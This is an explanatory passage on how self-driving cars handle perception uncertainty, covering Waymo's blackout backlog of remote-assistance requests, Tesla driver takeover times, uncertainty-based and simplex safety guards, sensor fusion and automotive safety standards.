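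Fortune reported that some Waymo cars stopped abruptly at junctions without crossing, while others stopped in the middle and forced traffic to swerve around them. One resident saw five of the cars crowding the junction outside his home. Waymo suspended the service that evening and resumed it the following afternoon.

Such a backlog can build up quickly. In an invented example, 100 cars send 10 requests a minute to staff who can clear 6. The queue grows by 4 a minute at first, then more slowly, because a waiting car sends no new requests. After five minutes about 16 cars are waiting, and a new request waits more than two and a half minutes. The queue levels off at 40 cars, when the other 60 send only the 6 requests a minute that staff can clear. Four in ten cars are then standing still, each for nearly seven minutes, and some of them may be blocking the rest.

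The same staff would have looked more than sufficient the day before. If each car normally asks for help once in 100 minutes, independently of the others, 100 cars send one request a minute on average. More than six would arrive in the same minute only about once in eight days. In a blackout, the requests are no longer independent, because every car becomes unsure at the same time for the same reason. Even a well-measured average rate is then little help in predicting how many requests will arrive at once.

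Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He called the episode an "operational management failure" because the company could not deal with so many cars needing help at once, and he thought it should have suspended the service sooner. In the invented queue, staff who could clear 10 requests a minute would have kept up, which partly supports his view. But the rule for when a car asks for help is also software, and Waymo's main change was there. It is giving the cars information about power outages so that they cross dark junctions more decisively. If that cut the requests in the example from 10 a minute to 5, the same staff could clear them all.

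Fewer requests may mean more risk, depending on how often the staff disagreed with the cars. Removing the check could cause accidents if they corrected one crossing in 50, but would only reduce delay if they approved every one. Waymo hasn't published how often the staff disagreed or how many requests the cars sent. It describes the confirmations as a precaution from its early deployment, when presumably fewer cars were sending requests.

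Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, raises another possible cause in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. He says that the industry has inadequate systems for sorting and assigning requests when there are too many, which can make delays grow faster than the shortage of staff would explain. He noticed that some of the taxis were blocking others, so the order of the answers mattered. If staff answer the fifth car in a line before the first, the fifth still cannot move. Treating the cars as one system might also reduce the number of questions. Five cars at the same junction could share one confirmation that the signal is dark, though each would still have to determine when the way was clear.

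Neither company's published account shows which uncertainty method, if any, triggers these alerts and requests. Tesla's software may measure visibility without estimating uncertainty, and Waymo's cars may ask for help because of a fixed rule about dark signals. The two cases therefore provide evidence about what happens after a warning, or without one, but not about whether ensembles or evidential networks work on the road.

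### Slowing, stopping and waiting for an answer

Slowing down is the easiest response, because it requires no one else and the car can speed up again later. In fog, the right speed depends on how far the car can see. Suppose the cameras can see 30 metres and the car takes half a second to react, then brakes as firmly as in the earlier examples. At 15 metres per second (54 kilometres per hour), it travels 7.5 metres before it brakes and 22.5 metres while braking, so it can just stop within the distance it can see. At 20 metres per second it would need 50 metres. This calculation requires an estimate of visibility, but not of whether anything is in the fog. However, a car that is much slower than the traffic around it may be hit from behind.

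Whether a full stop is safe depends on where the car stops. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, describes two fatal crashes in the United States involving Teslas that were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance switched on. Tesla redacted the reasons, so it is not publicly known whether uncertainty played any part in the stops.

Engineers use the term *minimal risk condition* for the state an automated car should reach when it can't continue. Smith has argued for four years that the definition needs a minimum standard. In the usual classification of automated driving, a level 4 car reaches a safe state without human help, while a level 3 car may depend on a person to take over. Smith says a car that pauses in an active lane to wait for remote help, in a way that a human driver would not, arguably belongs in level 3. Classifying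 it there would stop a company from counting such a pause as a safe outcome, though it would not get stopped cars out of junctions.

The harm caused by stopping also varies with circumstances. The braking threshold of 0.1% in the first section assumed that a stop causes 1 unit of harm and a collision 1,000. If stopping in a junction that five other cars have already half blocked causes 10 units, the threshold rises to 1%. A fixed threshold that works on an ordinary day can therefore be too cautious in a blackout. Stopping may also harm people outside the traffic jam. Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders* reports that the US Department of Transportation has urged developers to find ways to keep driverless vehicles from getting in the way of police, fire engines and ambulances.

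Remote help can't deal with an immediate hazard. In the 3 minutes and 20 seconds that a request waited in the invented queue, a car at 20 metres per second would travel 4 kilometres. The car has to slow down or stop safely before asking for help, and it has to be able to wait for an answer. Smith points out that the cars could not have received any help if the power cut had disabled all wireless communications, and that a car might reject its remote assistants' recommendations.

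### Drivers who have to take over

A Tesla's driver can respond faster than a remote assistant, but not instantly. *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (2019), which pooled 129 studies, found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds. People responded faster when the situation was urgent and more slowly when they were holding a phone or another device. Takeover times varied much more when there was no urgency. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 people in a driving simulator to resume control when they felt ready, and they took between about 2 and 26 seconds.

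If the driver takes the average 2.7 seconds to respond, a car travelling at 20 metres per second covers 54 metres before the driver acts and needs another 40 to stop. The warning must therefore come at least 94 metres before the obstacle. If the cameras can see only 30 metres in fog, a warning triggered by detecting the obstacle comes too late unless the car is already travelling at about 8.5 metres per second (30 kilometres per hour) or less. The fog itself has to trigger the alert as the car enters it.

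These times also depend on the driver noticing the warning. Most takeover experiments use a clear signal, often with a sound, and the participants know they are in a test. A silent yellow message on a screen may take longer to notice, which is presumably why the regulator asked about the missing chime.

A continuous display might prepare the driver better than a sudden alarm. Helldin and colleagues (2013) tested a display of how well the car could still drive itself, using 59 drivers in a simulator with snowy conditions. Drivers who saw the display took control faster on average when they needed to than those who did not. They also trusted the automation less, but spent more time looking away from the road.

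The researchers saw this as an advantage because the drivers could do other things without becoming less safe. That conclusion depends on the display being accurate. If it shows full confidence in low sun because the software has not recognised the glare, a driver who has learned to look away until the display changes is worse off than one who never had a display. The crashes in the Tesla inquiry may be examples of the misplaced trust that Amini and colleagues warned about, because the circumstances suggested to NHTSA that the drivers may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for intervening.

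A company's messages to customers can weaken the effect of its alerts. In its letter, the regulator quotes a Tesla post stating that "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions" and asks whether this is accurate. In 2025 Tanya Topka, who directs the regulator's defects office, questioned a Tesla feature that promoted FSD to drivers who seemed drowsy. She was concerned that it would encourage overreliance, and noted that it recommended the system when the driver might be unable to supervise it. Drowsy drivers are also likely to be among the slowest to take over.

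### Using uncertainty as a guard

If people respond too slowly, the car itself can act on the uncertainty. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) tested this in a simulated car that keeps its lane and follows the vehicle ahead. One network estimates the distance to that vehicle and another finds the lane. Rain and fog increase their errors and sometimes prevent the vehicle from being detected.

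The researchers first recorded the networks' measurements in different weather, together with the true position of the car. They then trained a Bayesian network to take a measurement and return the range of true situations that could have produced it. On the road, the program passes the most dangerous situation in this range to the controller. If the measured distance is 30 metres and the range runs from 18 to 33, the car behaves as if the vehicle ahead were 18 metres away.

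Miao and colleagues tried this in 45 scenarios where the original system had become unsafe, and the correction kept the car safe in 33 of them (73%). Trips in the corrected scenarios took 2.8% longer on average, so the correction did not succeed simply by stopping the car. The researchers attribute the 12 failures to the true situation lying outside the predicted range.

These results are better than a warning alone could give, but they come from a simulator, and human experts chose which kinds of weather to include. The guard receives only the reported measurements, not the image. A measurement of 30 metres therefore gets the same range in bright sunshine as in fog, and that range has to be wide enough for fog. When the perception network places an overturned lorry at the wrong distance, the guard would keep the car safe only if similar errors had occurred in the recordings. The added time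 was measured on trips that needed correction, and a fair test of the delay would include many ordinary trips that did not.

A guard that can request help needs a limit on its requests. *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues, 2026) applies such limits while a simulated car learns by trial and error to cross junctions without traffic lights. An ensemble of small networks with a shared base estimates both kinds of uncertainty. When either is high, an expert program takes over for a short stretch, and then the car must drive without help for a while. The total number of requests is also capped. The method raised the success rate by 5 to 7% over the same learning system without advice.

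The car treats its uncertainty as high when it exceeds a chosen percentile of its own recent values, and this rule is the part most relevant to Waymo's problem. With the 90th percentile, roughly one moment in ten counts as uncertain, however easy or hard the driving is. A fleet that used this rule in a blackout would send many requests for help at first, but the threshold would soon rise and the queue would shrink. The cars might then proceed through situations in which they needed help. Abouelazm and colleagues used the rule only in training, where a crash does no harm, and did not propose it as a safeguard on the road.

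### Simple checks that overrule the network

Some engineers think that safety should not depend on a network's uncertainty at all. In the 1990s the computer scientist Lui Sha developed the *simplex* design for control systems, which pairs a complex controller that performs well with a simple one that engineers can prove safe. The complex controller runs most of the time, but a monitor switches control to the simple one when the system approaches a dangerous state.

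Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, of whom Sha is one, apply this to the detection of obstacles. Their work extends an earlier design called Perception Simplex, in which a geometric program looks for solid objects in the lidar scan without trying to name them. Its developers proved that it detects any object at distance x whose height y satisfies

y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the lidar and the program's settings. Suppose k is 0.01 and b is 0.2 metres. The program is then certain to detect an object 60 centimetres tall from 40 metres away. Since the car needs 40 metres to stop from 20 metres per second, it can guarantee not to hit such an object at that speed, leaving out the time it takes to react. For an object only 30 centimetres tall, the guaranteed distance is 10 metres and the safe speed is 10 metres per second. An overturned lorry is tall enough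 for certain detection from much further away, and it makes no difference that the network has never seen one.

If the network misses an object that the geometric program has found, Perception Simplex stops the car. This is safe but crude, because any object in view is a reason to brake, even a car parked in the next lane. The new design adds two connections between the safety layer and the network. First, the safety layer can send the obstacle's position to the network's planner and request a new plan, and it takes over only if that plan is also unsafe. Second, the safety layer can use the network's estimate of where the lanes are. It then brakes for objects in the car's own lane, eases off the accelerator for those in neighbouring lanes and ignores the rest.

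The second connection breaks a rule of this kind of design, that the safe part must not rely on the unproven part. Bansal and colleagues prove that this does not weaken the guarantee if the borrowed information is independent of the function that the safety layer protects. If only obstacle detection fails, the guarantee still holds. The guarantee never covered the case where lane detection fails as well, but the connection does increase the risk in that case. Suppose a lane fault alone causes unsafe driving 10% of the time, an obstacle fault does so 50% of the time if uncorrected, and a lane fault misleads the safety layer 40% of the time. With both faults present, the chance of unsafe driving is 55% for the network alone, 10% with the older design and 28% with the new one.

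It therefore matters how often both fail together. In the simulated car, a single end-to-end network outputs both lane positions and obstacles, using the same camera and lidar. Neither output feeds into the other, so they meet the proof's definition of independence. But mud on the lens or low sun could spoil both at once.

### Where safety should rest

Bansal and colleagues accept that ensembles and similar methods can flag unreliable outputs, but object that these methods provide no deterministic guarantee. The evidence in earlier sections supports this objection, since even conformal prediction guarantees only an average success rate. For a solid, stationary object in the car's lane, the geometric check offers stronger protection because its proof doesn't depend on the training data.

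However, its guarantee assumes that obstacles stand still or move away from the car, so it would not have covered the pedestrian in the Tempe crash, who was crossing the road. It covers only whether an object exists, not what the object is or will do next, and it does not cover a misread traffic light. Unlike a check that reacts only to objects already in the way, an uncertainty estimate can make a car slow down because a shape at the roadside might be a pedestrian who might step out.

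The guarantee also assumes that every sensor works correctly, and the researchers ran their driving tests in clear daylight without traffic. Thick fog scatters a lidar's light, so a safe speed calculated from clear-day values of k and b would be too high. Even with the geometric proof, the safety layer would still need to detect when its own sensor had poor visibility, a task at which Tesla's visibility software failed.

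Independent sensors help because they tend to fail in different conditions. Radar, for example, works in glare and in most fog. NHTSA requested materials from Tesla, including everything related to an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". The document's contents are not public.

A second sensor's benefit depends on how the car combines it with the first. Suppose a camera and a radar each miss 1% of obstacles and each raise a false alarm on 1% of clear stretches, independently of each other. A car that brakes if either one detects something misses only 0.01% of obstacles but brakes falsely on about 2% of clear stretches. Requiring both to agree reduces false braking to 0.01% but raises misses to about 2%, roughly twice the rate with one sensor. The Tesla in the Williston crash required such agreement for unclassified objects.

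A good uncertainty estimate could let the car switch between these rules. In clear weather, the car could require the camera and radar to agree before braking. In glare, when the camera's estimate shows that it is unreliable, the radar could trigger the brakes alone. The fusion networks described earlier use the same principle to weight damaged sensors. This approach fails if the camera's estimated uncertainty stays low in the glare, so engineers would still need a simple check that works regardless of that estimate.

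### What the safety standards ask for

Three standards are relevant to these decisions, but none requires a particular uncertainty method or sets a maximum calibration error. They are voluntary in the United States, where the regulator acts mainly by investigating defects after cars go on sale.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, deals with hazards that arise when nothing is broken. A camera blinded by low sun has not malfunctioned, so ISO 26262, an older standard about malfunctions, does not cover the problem well. Under ISO 21448, manufacturers identify the conditions that could trigger dangerous behaviour, test the car in them, search for conditions that nobody has thought of, and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. They can test directly for a known hazard such as glare, but an overturned lorry is an unknown hazard until somebody identifies it. Estimates of epistemic uncertainty could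 help with the search even if they were too unreliable to control the brakes, because a fleet could save the scenes with the highest uncertainty for engineers to examine.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies to AI in vehicles. It calls for safety requirements for each AI component, evidence that the training and test data cover the conditions of use, and monitoring after release. A network that recognises poor visibility would need its own requirements, such as a maximum share of glare cases missed and a maximum delay. The regulator asked Tesla for much the same information after the event, in its questions about datasets and cutoffs.

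Koopman led the work on UL 4600, which was first published in 2020 and covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires a company to write a *safety case*, a structured argument that the vehicle is safe enough, with evidence for every claim. It lists subjects the argument must address and mistakes to avoid, but sets no pass mark. An independent assessor examines the safety case. The company must also choose indicators that show whether the assumptions in its argument still hold once its vehicles are in service.

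For a fleet that depends on remote confirmation, one such assumption might be that no car waits more than 30 seconds for an answer. If staff clear 6 requests a minute, the wait reaches that limit when three cars are in the queue. In the invented blackout, the queue grows by 4 cars a minute, so the indicator would show a problem after 45 seconds, when the company could still tell the other cars to pull over.
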